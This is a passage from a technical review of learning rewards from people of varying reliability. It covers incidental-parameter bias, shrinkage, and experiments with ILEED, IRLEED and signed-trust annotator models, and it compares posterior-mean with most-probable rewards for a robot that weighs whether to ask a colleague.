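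- **Independent comparisons.** In PRISM, 1,500 annotators supplied the 42,306 comparisons that Liu, Lu and Sun used, or about 28 each. If two people with the same background differ in reliability, each person's answers share a deviation that β(x) does not capture, and the intervals may be too narrow.

### Many people with few answers each

The vector γ has the same number of coefficients however many annotators there are. Fitting a separate β_i for each annotator adds one unknown per person, so recruiting more people does not make the existing β_i estimates more precise. Errors in the β_i estimates can also bias the shared reward, however many people there are.

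This is the *incidental-parameter problem*, which Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott described in 1948. *A Neyman-Orthogonalization Approach to the Incidental Parameter Problem in Likelihood Models* (Bonhomme, Jochmans and Weidner, 2024) uses their original example, in which a researcher measures each of N objects T times. Each object has its own mean, but all measurements have the same error variance. On average, the maximum-likelihood estimate of this variance is too small by a fraction 1/T. With two measurements per object, the estimate approaches half the true value as N grows, because each object's estimated mean is the midpoint of its two measurements, which is usually closer to them than the true mean is. Dividing by T − 1 instead of T removes the bias.

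*Revisiting the Neyman-Scott model* (2013) attributes the problem to the model rather than to maximum likelihood, arguing that a model whose number of unknowns grows with the sample is ill-defined. Either view leads to much the same practical advice. *Estimating grouped data models with a binary dependent variable and fixed effects* (2018) explains that the problem arises when the number of individuals grows but each supplies a small, fixed number of observations, as in a survey with a few rounds of interviews. It does not arise for a fixed set of groups with ever more observations in each. Maximum likelihood is therefore safe for six robot operators with thousands of recorded steps, but not for a crowd of workers who each answer a handful of questions.

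An invented example shows how large the bias can be. Every annotator has β = 1 and answers two questions, with gaps of 1 and 0.5. The learner fixes the first gap at 1 and estimates the second gap and a separate β_i ≥ 0 for each annotator.

If an annotator gets both answers right, a very large β_i fits those answers almost perfectly, as long as the second gap is positive. About 28% of annotators get only the first answer right, and 17% get only the second. The likelihood of the larger group's answers is highest when β_i is very large and the second gap is so small that the second answer still has about a 50% chance of being right. As the number of annotators grows, the estimate of the second gap therefore tends to 0 instead of the true value, 0.5. If the learner knew that every β_i was 1, its estimate from the same data would tend to 0.5.

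Real datasets are less extreme. In one that Jin and colleagues used, 624 workers made 12,728 comparisons of how hard texts were to read, or about 20 each. If all the gaps were 1, the estimate for a worker with β = 1 would have a standard error of about 0.5 after 20 answers. A worker with β = 2 would get all 20 right 8% of the time, making their estimated β infinite.

Jin and colleagues prove local convergence for a model with one free accuracy parameter per user, and state that the squared error is of order n² log(mn²) / (mk), for n items, m users and k comparisons per user. Recruiting more users can't substitute for asking each of them more questions, because the squared error includes the errors in all m accuracy parameters, and a few answers from a user can't determine that user's parameter precisely. The stated order doesn't reflect this because it treats the curvature of the loss as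 a constant. The loss is an average over users, so its curvature in each accuracy parameter shrinks as 1/m.

Bonhomme and colleagues offer a more general correction. Ordinary maximum likelihood gives valid intervals for the shared parameters only if N is small compared with T. Their estimating equations are insensitive to errors in the individual parameters up to a chosen order q, and they use sample splitting to estimate the individual parameters from separate data. With this method, N need only be small compared with T to the power q. For 1,500 annotators with 28 answers each, N/T is 54, N/T² is 1.9 and N/T³ is 0.07, so a third-order correction might be enough. They used the method to estimate how co-authors' abilities combine in teams of economists, where most authors have few joint papers, but did not apply it to reward learning.

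### Shrinkage

A simpler remedy is to assume that people's β values come from a common distribution. The learner then pulls each person's estimate towards the population mean, and pulls hardest where there is least data. This is *shrinkage*, and a standard formula for it is

new estimate = ω × (own estimate) + (1 − ω) × (population mean), where ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the true values of β across annotators, and V is the sampling variance of this annotator's estimate. Suppose β has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 across annotators, and one annotator's estimate is 2. If that estimate has a standard error of 0.5, as after the 20 answers above, ω is about 0.5 and the new estimate is 1.5. With 100 answers, ω would be about 0.83 and the new estimate 1.83. An infinite estimate needs a different treatment, such as the Gaussian prior that Shejole and colleagues place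 directly on β.

If the learner estimates the population mean and τ² from the same data, the approach is called *empirical Bayes*. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applies it to PRISM's ratings, which run from 0 to 100. The method starts from one reward model trained on everyone's preferences. For each annotator, it then fits a straight line from the model's reward to that person's ratings, and shrinks the slope and offset towards the population averages. These parameters describe how someone uses the rating scale rather than how noisy their choices are, so the method is related to the joint fit but isn't an instance of it. The statistical problem is the same, though, and the 1,394 annotators gave between 6 and 144 ratings each.

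| Method | Typical error in predicting withheld ratings |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 27.1 |
| One line for everyone | 25.5 |
| A separate line for each annotator | 23.7 |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.3 |

Shrinkage reduced the error by 8.6% compared with a single line. Shrinking only the offsets reduced it by 7.5%, but an offset does not affect one person's comparison of two answers, because it shifts both ratings equally. Also shrinking the slope, the closer analogue of β, added only about one percentage point. The model still ordered 68% of preference pairs correctly, because a line with a positive slope cannot change the order of two answers.

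The benefit of shrinkage also depends on how much data each person supplies. According to Raj, shrinkage was worse than a single line at around three ratings per person and better from five onwards, whereas separate lines without shrinkage needed 20 ratings to match the single line. Shrinkage made predictions worse for 28% of annotators. It moves estimates for people with few ratings furthest towards the average, which is a particular concern if those people come mostly from under-represented groups.

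Raj also proves that, with enough annotators, a version of the method does almost as well as one that uses the true τ². The guarantee is loose for a dataset the size of PRISM. With the constants given for PRISM, its leading term allows almost 40% more error than the ideal method, while the excess in simulations is about 0.2%.

Making β depend on background characteristics also avoids incidental parameters, but it helps only if those characteristics predict reliability. Liu, Lu and Sun found statistically significant effects of age, location and familiarity with chatbots on PRISM. Raj tested whether six characteristics explained people's slopes and offsets. After correction for multiple tests, only the link between gender and the offset remained significant, and it explained under 2% of the variation. The two findings concern different quantities, and a statistically significant effect can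 be small, but they suggest that background is a poor substitute for data on the individual.

### Sequences and neural networks

Most of these results concern single comparisons. Each choice in a demonstration also contributes information, with differences between soft Q-values in place of reward gaps, but in demonstrations β also affects which choices the learner sees. A precise demonstrator seldom leaves the best route, so their record contains little about other states. A noisy demonstrator wanders into those states and has to choose there, which is a second reason weaker demonstrators can be informative. The calculation for a single choice does not include this effect.

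For sequences, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) gives strong results for a single behaviour policy with β fixed at 1 and a known discount factor. It leaves the form of the reward open and estimates quantities that depend on the reward, such as the difference in return between two policies. The method relies on the fact that log π(a | s), the logarithm of the demonstrator's choice probabilities, is one of the rewards that explain the behaviour. It differs from the true reward only by potential shaping, which does not affect differences in return between policies that start from the same states. A learner can therefore use log π in place of the true reward when comparing such policies.

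The learner still has to estimate π and the transition probabilities. It can use flexible machine-learning methods, but their errors would normally bias the answer. Van der Laan and colleagues add a correction that cancels the leading effect of these errors. If the estimates of π and the transitions improve fast enough with more data, the corrected estimate has valid confidence intervals and the lowest possible variance in large samples.

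None of the work described above extends this theory to the joint fit. With several demonstrators, log π_i measures differences in return in units that depend on β_i, so a learner would have to estimate the ratios between the β values and decide how to weight each record. The theory also requires every action to have a probability above some positive minimum. A demonstrator who never makes a mistake violates this, because the mistaken actions have probability zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The proof for IRLEED shows that the true θ is among the maximisers of the likelihood, but it doesn't provide a convergence rate or confidence intervals.

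Liu, Lu and Sun fit a linear reward to 2,048 features from a pretrained language model in their experiments on chatbot answers, but developers usually train the whole neural network on the comparisons, as the survey by Liu and colleagues describes. The loss is then not convex in the network's weights even if every β is known, so the argument from biconvexity fails. Many settings of the weights also produce the same reward function, so the information matrix has no inverse and the variance formula does not apply. Confidence intervals for a policy's return may be a more realistic goal, since van der Laan and colleagues obtain them without having to identify the reward.

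## Experiments with learned reliability

Researchers can test a learned reward by comparing it with the true one, or by training a policy on it and measuring the policy's return, which is the true reward it earns. Most experiments on learned reliability measure only return. This is weak evidence that the learned reward is accurate, though it may be all a robot's owner cares about. A policy can improve simply because the learner gave less weight to bad recordings.

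### Demonstrators simulated from the fitted model

In the easiest tests, the demonstrations come from the same equations that the learner fits. ILEED, which learns a policy but no reward, was first tested this way. Beliaev and colleagues reported in 2022 that it outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average. The settings appear to be 16 grid-world experiments and seven sets of robot recordings. Of these 23, ILEED beat the best competitor in 13, tied in eight and lost in two, so the reported 21 includes ties.

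In the grid worlds, ten simulated demonstrators each followed a trained policy for a fixed share of their steps and otherwise acted at random. One world penalised collisions with obstacles, and a perfect score there was close to 1. When one demonstrator followed the policy 99% of the time and the other nine only 1%, ILEED scored 0.91 and behaviour cloning 0.18. But ILEED also led when all ten followed the policy 99% of the time, scoring 0.94 to behaviour cloning's 0.63. That lead can't have come from telling good demonstrators from bad ones, because all ten were equally reliable. The few random actions don't explain behaviour cloning's low score either, as the trained policy still scores 0.94 with ten times as many. Behaviour cloning must have failed for another reason, perhaps a poor local optimum, which may also explain some of ILEED's lead in the mixed groups.

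Local optima affected ILEED. Beliaev and colleagues ran it from 20 random starting points and kept the result with the highest likelihood. In a world with a strip of lava, ILEED's chance of beating the best demonstrator was 63% with one start and 95% with 20.

A test with three tasks in a row gives better evidence that it helps to know which demonstrator gave each demonstration. The agent had to unlock a door, cross lava and walk to a goal. Each of three demonstrators was expert at one task and acted almost at random in the other two. Averaged over the tasks, the best demonstrator scored 0.44, behaviour cloning 0.10 and ILEED 0.70. ILEED's score fell to 0.19 when it assigned each demonstrator a single expertise level for all tasks, and to 0.10 without labels showing who gave each demonstration.

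IRLEED adds a reward and a bias term for each demonstrator. Beliaev and Pedarsani tested it on a grid world with five demonstrators at a time, each following the soft Bellman policy for a biased version of the true reward. They tested all 121 combinations of 11 levels of precision (β) and 11 levels of accuracy (the size of the bias), with 100 random seeds for each. IRLEED's policy earned 30.3% more reward on average than the policy from maximum-entropy IRL. This average depends on the choice of settings, and only 11 of the 121 had unbiased demonstrators.

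The grid world is also the only environment where the paper examines the recovered reward. It does this with a picture of one setting, in which biased demonstrators visited the top left corner too often. Maximum-entropy IRL overvalued that corner, and IRLEED corrected the mistake. The paper gives no numerical error for the reward across the 121 settings.

The simulated biases were also easy to average out, because each demonstrator's errors were independent of the others' and had a mean of zero. At the largest setting, each weight in a demonstrator's reward was typically off by 0.5, but the average over five demonstrators was typically off by only 0.22. None of the settings included a misconception shared by all five demonstrators, which would not have cancelled.

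The next experiments used two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole) and landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander). Three demonstrators chose actions by the Boltzmann rule from a trained Q function, with a random neural network added in the biased settings. IRLEED's neural version models demonstrators in the same form. The baseline, IQ-Learn, is the same algorithm except that it pools all the data. The table gives the learners' scores as multiples of the best demonstrator's return, averaged over 30 seeds. The learners could interact with the simulator in Cartpole but had only the recorded demonstrations in Lunar Lander.

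| Demonstrators | Cartpole: best demonstrator | IQ-Learn | IRLEED | Lunar Lander: best demonstrator | IQ-Learn | ILEED | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy and biased | 260 | 0.97 | 1.55 | 171 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.34 |
| Noisy only | 500 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 213 | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.18 |
| Biased only | 411 | 1.03 | 1.09 | 166 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| Neither | 500 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 277 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.98 |

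IRLEED gains essentially nothing on clean data, as it should. The figure of 1.55 looks so large partly because the best demonstrator was poor. It corresponds to a return of about 400, out of a maximum of 500 in Cartpole. When the demonstrators were only noisy, IQ-Learn already reached 92% of that maximum, so no method could have improved on it by more than 9%.

### Demonstrators from elsewhere

Real novices don't behave as the fitted equations describe. Pan and colleagues retested ILEED in November 2026 with six simulated demonstrators on four tasks in which a simulated body runs, walks or swims. Each demonstrator's record mixed steps from a fully trained policy with steps from an early, half-trained one. The mistakes were therefore systematic, whereas ILEED models them as random. The share of steps from the fully trained policy ranged from 10% to 90% across demonstrators in one test and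 from 5% to 15% in another.

ILEED beat behaviour cloning in five of the eight comparisons and lost the other three. On the four-legged "ant" in the wider test, ILEED scored 1,428 and behaviour cloning 1,342, while a method that trained only on the good steps scored 5,660. Pan and colleagues' method scored 6,085, but it could train in the simulator, and its model matches how they generated the data. They did not test IRLEED.

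Results on human data are also mixed. Beliaev and colleagues tested ILEED on the nut task with one expertise level per operator, using Mandlekar and colleagues' recordings of six robot operators. The next table compares ILEED with the strongest version of behaviour cloning, which has a memory of earlier steps.

| Operators | Behaviour cloning | ILEED | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
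| Worse pair | 39.3% | 46.7% | 7.4 |
| Okay pair | 45.3% | 53.3% | 8.0 |
| Better pair | 66.0% | 72.7% | 6.7 |
| Worse and okay | 55.3% | 59.3% | 4.0 |
| Worse and better | 73.3% | 77.3% | 4.0 |
| Okay and better | 74.0% | 77.3% | 3.3 |
| All six | 78.0% | 78.0% | 0.0 |

ILEED helped most when the data came from a pair of operators with similar skill, and not at all with the full mixture. If it worked by separating skilled operators from unskilled ones, it should have helped most when the data contained both. The mixed sets are also larger, so perhaps the method mainly helps when data are scarce. With three runs per cell, the smaller gaps could be chance.

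In the same paper, Beliaev and colleagues checked estimated expertise against an outside measure of human skill, chess ratings. They took king-and-pawn endgames from about ten million online games, divided the players into five bands by rating, and treated each band as one demonstrator. Estimated expertise rose with rating, from 0.921 for the weakest band to 0.933 for the strongest, although the top two bands differed by only 0.0001. The resulting policy played badly, losing the equivalent of 3.3 pawns per move on average, but it did better than behaviour cloning, which lost 4.0, and random moves, which lost 12.3.

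IRLEED's one test with human data used two Atari games, Space Invaders and Qbert. Beliaev and Pedarsani combined recordings of a trained program with recordings of skilled human players and averaged the results over five seeds.

| Game | Training data | ILEED | IQ-Learn | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | Program | 783 | 754 | 768 |
| | Humans | 110 | 179 | 123 |
| | Both | 802 | 755 | 910 |
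| Qbert | Program | 5,926 | 8,092 | 8,049 |
| | Humans | 0 | 809 | 1,087 |
| | Both | 5,511 | 8,182 | 9,336 |

On the combined data, IRLEED scored 17% higher than IQ-Learn and 41% higher than ILEED, averaged over the two games. Adding the human recordings to the program's data raised IRLEED's score by 16% to 18% but barely improved IQ-Learn's.

This result is useful, but it has little to do with skill. The humans played better than the program, averaging 1,801 in Space Invaders to its 1,285. Their recordings were hard to learn from because they came from screenshots of a web browser, with different colours and a different frame rate. The experiment also treated all the human players as one demonstrator, so IRLEED estimated one β and one bias for all of them.

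The last test used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The three sources were an expert policy with a return of 3,457, a partly trained one with 2,121 and a barely trained one with 216, and each supplied 1,000 steps. IRLEED again did better than IQ-Learn on the mixture, but both did worse than when they trained on the expert's data alone, so anyone who knew which source was the expert should have discarded the other two. This isn't possible when no source is an expert, which is the case Kim and colleagues designed their alternative to likelihood fitting for.

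### Annotators who answer at random or in reverse

Comparisons are simpler to simulate than demonstrations, so Hosseini and colleagues used them to check the learned reward before training any policies. Four simulated annotators each judged a separate set of 256 trajectory pairs. Reliable annotators followed the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, random ones had β = 0 and adversarial ones had β = −1. Because a reward and its exact reverse fit the data equally well, the main risk was learning the reversed one. Hosseini and colleagues counted a run as correct if the learned reward had a correlation above 0.5 with the true one, which is a good test of the sign but lenient otherwise. The table gives the share of correct runs out of 200.

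| Annotators | Initial reward zero | Initial reward large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

Both columns use the same likelihood, so the difference comes entirely from where the search starts. If the reward starts at zero and all annotators have equal trust, the first step is an ordinary pooled fit, and the majority decides its direction. Later steps raise the trust in annotators who agree with that direction and make the trust in those who oppose it negative. If the reward starts out large and random, the first annotators to gain trust are those who happen to agree with its arbitrary ranking.

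They then tried all 66 possible mixtures of ten annotators. Starting from zero, the learner found the correct sign about 99% of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered adversarial ones. It did no better than chance when the numbers were equal, and it failed when adversaries were in the majority. Random annotators made little difference except near a tie.

Hosseini and colleagues ran their policy experiments on four simulated control tasks. On three of them, one annotator in four was adversarial or random, and they averaged the results over ten seeds. They built their method on PEBBLE, which alternates between learning a reward from comparisons and training a policy on it, and which treats all annotators alike. They also compared it with RIME and MCP, which are designed to withstand wrong answers but do not account for who gave them.

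The methods differed most when one annotator was adversarial. When a robot arm had to sweep an object into a hole, policies trained with signed trust succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a policy trained on the true reward. RIME succeeded about half as often as signed trust, and PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero. On a running task, signed trust earned about 800, and the best alternative, RIME, earned at most 570. When the fourth annotator answered at random instead, every method learned the sweeping task and the gaps were smaller. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that RIME and MCP were at a disadvantage in the adversarial tests, because neither was built for an annotator who reverses every answer.

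An adversarial annotator can be more useful than a random one. On a walking task with two reliable and two random annotators, the policy earned 533 after 500 comparisons when the fifth annotator was adversarial and 263 when it was random. The average advantage over four such pairs of mixtures was 98 after 500 comparisons and 36 after 1,000, and it was gone by 3,000. These figures come from only five seeds per mixture.

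The ablation, in which Hosseini and colleagues switched on parts of the method one at a time, is less favorable to β. The full method learns a trust value for each annotator and also multiplies each annotator's share of the reward loss by their trust relative to the average, a weight that maximum likelihood does not include. An annotator with half the maximum trust therefore has about a quarter of the influence on the reward when gaps are small. On the walking task with two reliable, two random and one adversarial annotator, the full method earned about 950. Without the extra weights, it levelled off at about 550 because the random annotators continued to distort the reward. A learner with a flip rate for each annotator instead of a signed β reached about 850 before dropping to roughly 700. The main results therefore depend on the added weights, without which signed trust did worse than the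 flip-rate model.

### Crowd workers and chatbot annotators

The best evidence about rewards recovered from real people comes from two crowdsourced datasets with known answers. In one, 4,091 workers made 250,249 judgements about which of two faces was older. The other, a slightly smaller version of the reading-difficulty dataset that Jin and colleagues used, has 11,763 judgements of pairs of passages. Shejole and colleagues fitted a reward to each face or passage and measured how often the rewards put two items in the right order.

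| Model | Faces | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, no reliability | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Flip rate for each worker (Crowd-BT) | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| Signed β for each worker, gradient steps | 79.20% | 69.53% |
| Signed β for each worker, EM | 79.21% | 69.59% |

Learned reliability improved accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on faces and by 1.5 to 2 points on passages. The gain on faces was small partly because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed test questions about large age gaps. Shejole and colleagues then added fake workers, up to 44% of the total, who guessed, always picked the same side or reversed their answers. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model became much worse, and the models with a signed β held up best. Learned reliability therefore seems most useful when nobody has screened out bad workers.

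Learning reliability can also hurt performance slightly. In simulations without adversaries, the reliability models did better than the ordinary one when data were plentiful, but their performance declined when each worker had answered few questions, because they had more parameters to estimate.

For chatbots, nobody knows the true reward, so Huang and colleagues measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model. Their main dataset, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons by 227 people, with four judgements per comparison. They trained two small chatbots, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with the labels and agreement weights from their confusion-matrix method. The baselines gave every annotator an equal vote. A second dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its annotators, so they treated each position in the list of judgements as one annotator.

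The experiments covered three training algorithms, two chatbots, two datasets and three scores, for a total of 36 comparisons. The reliability-aware version was ahead in 32 of them, and the gain was statistically significant in 15. Ten of those 15 involved SimPO, an algorithm that is sensitive to bad labels. On HelpSteer2, for example, training with SimPO alone reduced Llama's win rate on a set of hard prompts from 36.9% to 6.1%. Adding the reliability estimates raised it to 26.1%, a large improvement but still below the win rate before training.

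The gains with a more standard algorithm, direct preference optimisation (DPO), were smaller. Huang and colleagues used Llama and MultiPref for their ablation, which gives these win rates on the hard prompts:

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO with equal votes | 43.7% |
| Weights for agreement, no reliability estimates | 42.5% |
| Reliability estimates, no weights for agreement | 45.4% |
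| Both | 46.6% |

Most of the benefit comes from the estimated labels, but it isn't clear that estimating reliability is what improved them. The method labelled 29% of MultiPref's comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under equal voting, and all versions discard ties before training. It therefore trained on 19% fewer comparisons, and those it dropped were presumably the most contested. Huang and colleagues tested a simpler filter that removed judgements the annotators had marked as unsure. It reached 45.2%, but it removed only 4% of the judgements. A fairer control would give everyone an equal vote and discard as many contested comparisons as the full method does. The 42.5% in the table is some evidence that giving contested comparisons less weight doesn't help by itself, though that is milder than deleting them.

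The reliability scores averaged 0.65 on MultiPref. Huang and colleagues found that most of the annotators with very low scores had labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate. Small samples also make a separate β for each person unreliable.

### Noise parameter or bias term

IRLEED adds both β_i and ε_i to a pooled fit, and Beliaev and Pedarsani never tested either one alone. On the grid world, IRLEED's advantage over maximum-entropy IRL grew as the demonstrators became more biased, especially if they were also precise. When demonstrators were noisy but fairly accurate, both methods could do well. This indirectly suggests that most of the advantage there came from the bias term, which fits the earlier result that noise alone often doesn't change the ranking of options.

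The results on Cartpole and Lunar Lander don't favour either term as clearly. Compared with IQ-Learn, IRLEED gained 9% and 12% on the two tasks when demonstrators were only noisy, 6% and 15% when they were only biased, and 60% and 65% when they were both. But the bias network can absorb some of the effects of noise, and β some of the effects of bias, so knowing which flaw the data had isn't enough to tell which parameter corrected it. ILEED, which models only noise, gained about 1% over IQ-Learn on Lunar Lander's noisy demonstrators. It also ignores how actions lead to later states, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of β either.

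The gains are also smaller when the data fit the model less closely. IRLEED and ILEED both improved most with demonstrators who followed the assumed equations. On Atari, where the demonstrators did not, IRLEED gained 14% and 21% over IQ-Learn. ILEED gained 4.8 percentage points on average with the six robot operators and had no consistent advantage with Pan and colleagues' half-trained policies. In Hosseini and colleagues' policy experiments, which used comparisons, every annotator had a β of 1, 0 or −1, which their model can represent exactly.

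Few of the tests involved people, and the next table shows what each of those tests estimated.

| Experiment | People | Reliability estimates | Learned a shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRLEED, Atari | Skilled players | One for the whole group | Yes |
| ILEED, robot arm | 6 operators | One per person | No |
| ILEED, chess | Players in five rating bands | One per band | No |
| Signed β, faces | 4,091 workers | One per person | Yes |
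| Confusion matrices, MultiPref | 227 annotators | One matrix per person | No |

None of these experiments fits a shared reward and a separate β for each person to human demonstrations. Only the crowd-worker experiment combines a shared reward with a reliability estimate for each person, and its workers compared fixed items instead of giving demonstrations. The six robot operators' recordings would be an obvious dataset to try first, because they are public and include the operators' identities.

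## Why the method returns a single reward

The joint fit returns one reward vector, θ, which a planner then treats as correct. The likelihood assigns a number to every candidate reward, and the learner selects one only when it takes the maximum, as maximum likelihood requires by definition. Kim and colleagues describe both maximum-entropy and Bayesian IRL as recovering a single reward under an assumed model of behaviour. This fairly describes common practice, but the model doesn't require a single reward, because a Bayesian learner can keep the whole posterior.

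The method returns a single reward for two practical reasons. First, a planner has to rank policies, and rewards that disagree don't provide a single ranking until someone decides how to weigh them. Second, with enough data, it hardly matters which single reward is chosen. If the model is correct and a convention fixes what the data cannot determine, the posterior narrows around the truth at a rate of 1/√n. On the robot's track, with β known and 80% of steps ending at the dock, the standard error of the dock reward w is about 0.79 after 10 steps and 0.08 after 1,000. The peak, mean and median of such a narrow posterior would nearly always lead to the same plan.

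### When the mean reward is enough

A planner may need only one reward even when the posterior is wide. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined the Boltzmann likelihood with a prior and asked which policy is best on average over the resulting posterior. A policy's return is its occupancy-weighted average reward divided by 1 − γ, and its occupancy d does not depend on the reward. The return is therefore linear in r, so averaging it over the posterior gives

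expected return of π = Σ d(s, a) × (mean of r(s, a)) / (1 − γ)

The expected return of a policy π over the posterior equals its return under the posterior mean reward. A planner that maximises only expected return, and will learn nothing more about the reward, can therefore optimise the mean reward and discard the rest of the posterior.

*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the same argument to regret, the expected shortfall from the best policy, and adds a test of whether the remaining uncertainty about the reward matters. If the policy that is optimal for the mean reward has zero regret in every environment under consideration, it is optimal in all of them under every reward the posterior still allows.

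Ramachandran and Amir state their theorem for many ways of combining the losses from different starting states, including taking the largest, but linearity justifies it only for sums and averages. Suppose there are two candidate rewards, and the planner's choice in one state is bad if the first is true, while its choice in another state is bad if the second is true. Each choice may have the lowest expected loss in its own state, but together they guarantee a bad choice in one of the two states, whichever reward is true.

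### The most likely reward and the mean reward

The theorem supports using a single reward, but that reward is the posterior mean, which can lead to a different action from the most likely reward. Suppose a cleaning robot finds papers on a desk, a situation that no demonstrator faced. Three candidate rewards, which had equal prior probability, remain after the fit. The papers are rubbish under R1 and somebody's work under R2 and R3, which differ in how much harm stacking the papers does.

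| Candidate | Posterior probability | Throw away | Stack | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 40% | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| R2 | 35% | −20 | 7 | 8 |
| R3 | 25% | −20 | 3 | 8 |
| Mean reward | | −8 | 5.6 | 4.8 |

The maximum-likelihood reward is R1, so a planner that uses it throws the papers away. This has a 60% chance of being a bad mistake, but R2 and R3 split that 60%, so each is less likely than R1. A planner that uses the mean reward stacks the papers, although stacking is not the best action under any of the three candidates.

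However, the mean depends on the scale of each candidate, which can't be determined from the demonstrations when β is unknown. Multiplying R1 by 10 and dividing its β values by 10 leaves its likelihood unchanged, but the mean reward for throwing the papers away rises to 28, above the 27.2 for stacking, so the robot now throws them away. The most likely reward gives the same action at any scale. If the learner can't determine the sign either, and gives a reward and its reverse equal probability, the mean is zero for every policy. A learner that uses the mean must therefore choose how to compare rewards that fit with different β values, and can't base that choice on the data.

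Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue for using the most probable reward under the posterior. They show that maximum-entropy IRL is equivalent to finding this reward under a uniform prior. They object to the posterior mean because it averages over infinitely many rewards that conflict with the observed behaviour. In their example, five states form a row, with a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left otherwise, and the other returns to the left end. The best policy, which the demonstrator follows, always tries to move right. A planner that uses the posterior mean stays at the left end once it is there, while the most probable reward gives the correct policy.

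The prior contributes to this result. Choi and Kim centred it on the true rewards but also restricted both rewards to between 0 and 1. The restriction leaves the prior's peak at the true rewards but moves its means to about 0.47 and 0.54, which make the two ends look almost equally good. Their objection doesn't depend entirely on that prior, though, because with a uniform prior the posterior's peak still gave the correct policy and its mean did worse than before.

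They also compared the most probable reward with the posterior mean on simulated grids. With the same likelihood and prior, the most probable reward led to a smaller loss in seven of eight comparisons. In four of these, they drew the true rewards from the prior, so the exact mean should have had the smallest average loss if the demonstrator had followed the assumed likelihood. But the demonstrator was optimal, the mean was estimated from random samples, and each figure averaged only ten datasets. Any of these could explain the gap. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the most probable reward is easier to compute well, but weaker evidence that it is the better target.

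### Deciding whether to ask

Both the mean and the peak are poor guides to whether the robot should ask someone before it acts. If the robot knew which candidate was true, it would earn 10 with probability 40% and 8 with probability 60%, or 8.8 on average. Without asking, it can expect at most 5.6, by stacking the papers. Asking could therefore raise its expected reward by up to 3.2. A robot that has kept only R1 expects to earn 10 by throwing them away, and it never has a reason to ask because no answer could improve on that.

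The posterior also helps it choose whom to ask. Suppose one colleague can tell with 95% accuracy whether the papers are rubbish, and another with 70%.

| | Expected reward after asking | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.6 | |
| Colleague who is right 70% of the time | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| Colleague who is right 95% of the time | 7.76 | 2.16 |

If interrupting the better colleague subtracts 1 from the gain and interrupting the other subtracts 0.1, the robot should ask the better one. If interrupting the better colleague subtracts 2, the robot should ask the other, because the net gain is 0.3 rather than the 0.16 it would get from asking the better one.

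With demonstrations, the learner can choose where the next one starts. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) illustrates this with a grid of mud, water and lava, whose rewards the learner doesn't know. The learner calculates how much a demonstration from each starting cell should reduce its uncertainty, and asks for one from the most informative cell.

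A learner can also ask targeted questions without a posterior. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) fits a reward by maximum likelihood, then asks the demonstrator for more demonstrations that focus on particular features. It assigns the new demonstrations high rationality for those features and low rationality for the rest, because the person was told what to concentrate on. Such a learner can choose which features to ask about, but without a posterior it cannot weigh the value of an answer against the effort of getting it.

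### Caution where data are thin

A planner may also need to avoid a small chance of disaster. Suppose further evidence raises the probability of R1 to 90%, with 5% each for R2 and R3. The mean reward is now 7 for throwing the papers away and 5.9 for stacking them. A planner that maximises expected return throws them away and accepts a 10% chance of −20. A cautious planner stacks them, since stacking never earns less than 3. A planner that keeps only the mean reward has just the 7 and the 5.9, so it cannot make this trade-off.

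Returning a single reward matters most in states that demonstrators rarely visited, where candidate rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well can differ widely. The fitted reward still assigns a number to each of these states, with nothing to distinguish it from numbers supported by thousands of choices.

### Choices that go unnoticed

When several rewards fit the data equally well, the one the learner returns depends on something else, such as where the search starts. The starting point determined how often Hosseini and colleagues' learner found the right sign. A failed run still returns a reward, and nothing in the output shows that the exact opposite reward would have fitted just as well.

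Choi and Kim show that the penalties in several IRL methods are equivalent to priors. The same is true of the bias penalty in Beliaev and Pedarsani's IRLEED. Subtracting (λ/2)‖ε_i‖² from the log-likelihood gives the same estimate as assuming that each entry of ε_i comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. IRLEED returns only the peak of the resulting posterior, but the posterior's width can also be informative.

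For the two drivers whose behaviour implies weights of −3 and −1 on left turns, the penalised estimate of the shared weight is −2 when β is known and λ = 1. With a flat prior on the shared weight, its posterior is normal with variance 1/(λN), where N is the number of drivers, so the standard deviation is 0.71 and a 95% interval runs from −3.4 to −0.6. This calculation already assumes unlimited recordings of both drivers, so recording them for longer cannot narrow the interval. Only adding drivers can, and only if their biases are independent and average zero. In the biased model, the n in the 1/√n argument for a single estimate is therefore the number of demonstrators, which is between three and ten in most experiments.

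### Confidence intervals in use

The smallest change to the method is to keep the maximum-likelihood estimate and report an interval around it. Liu, Lu and Sun did this for the reward they fitted to the PRISM comparisons, using the normal approximation described under statistical efficiency. They then scored the answers that two chatbots, Zephyr and Dolly, gave to 805 new prompts.

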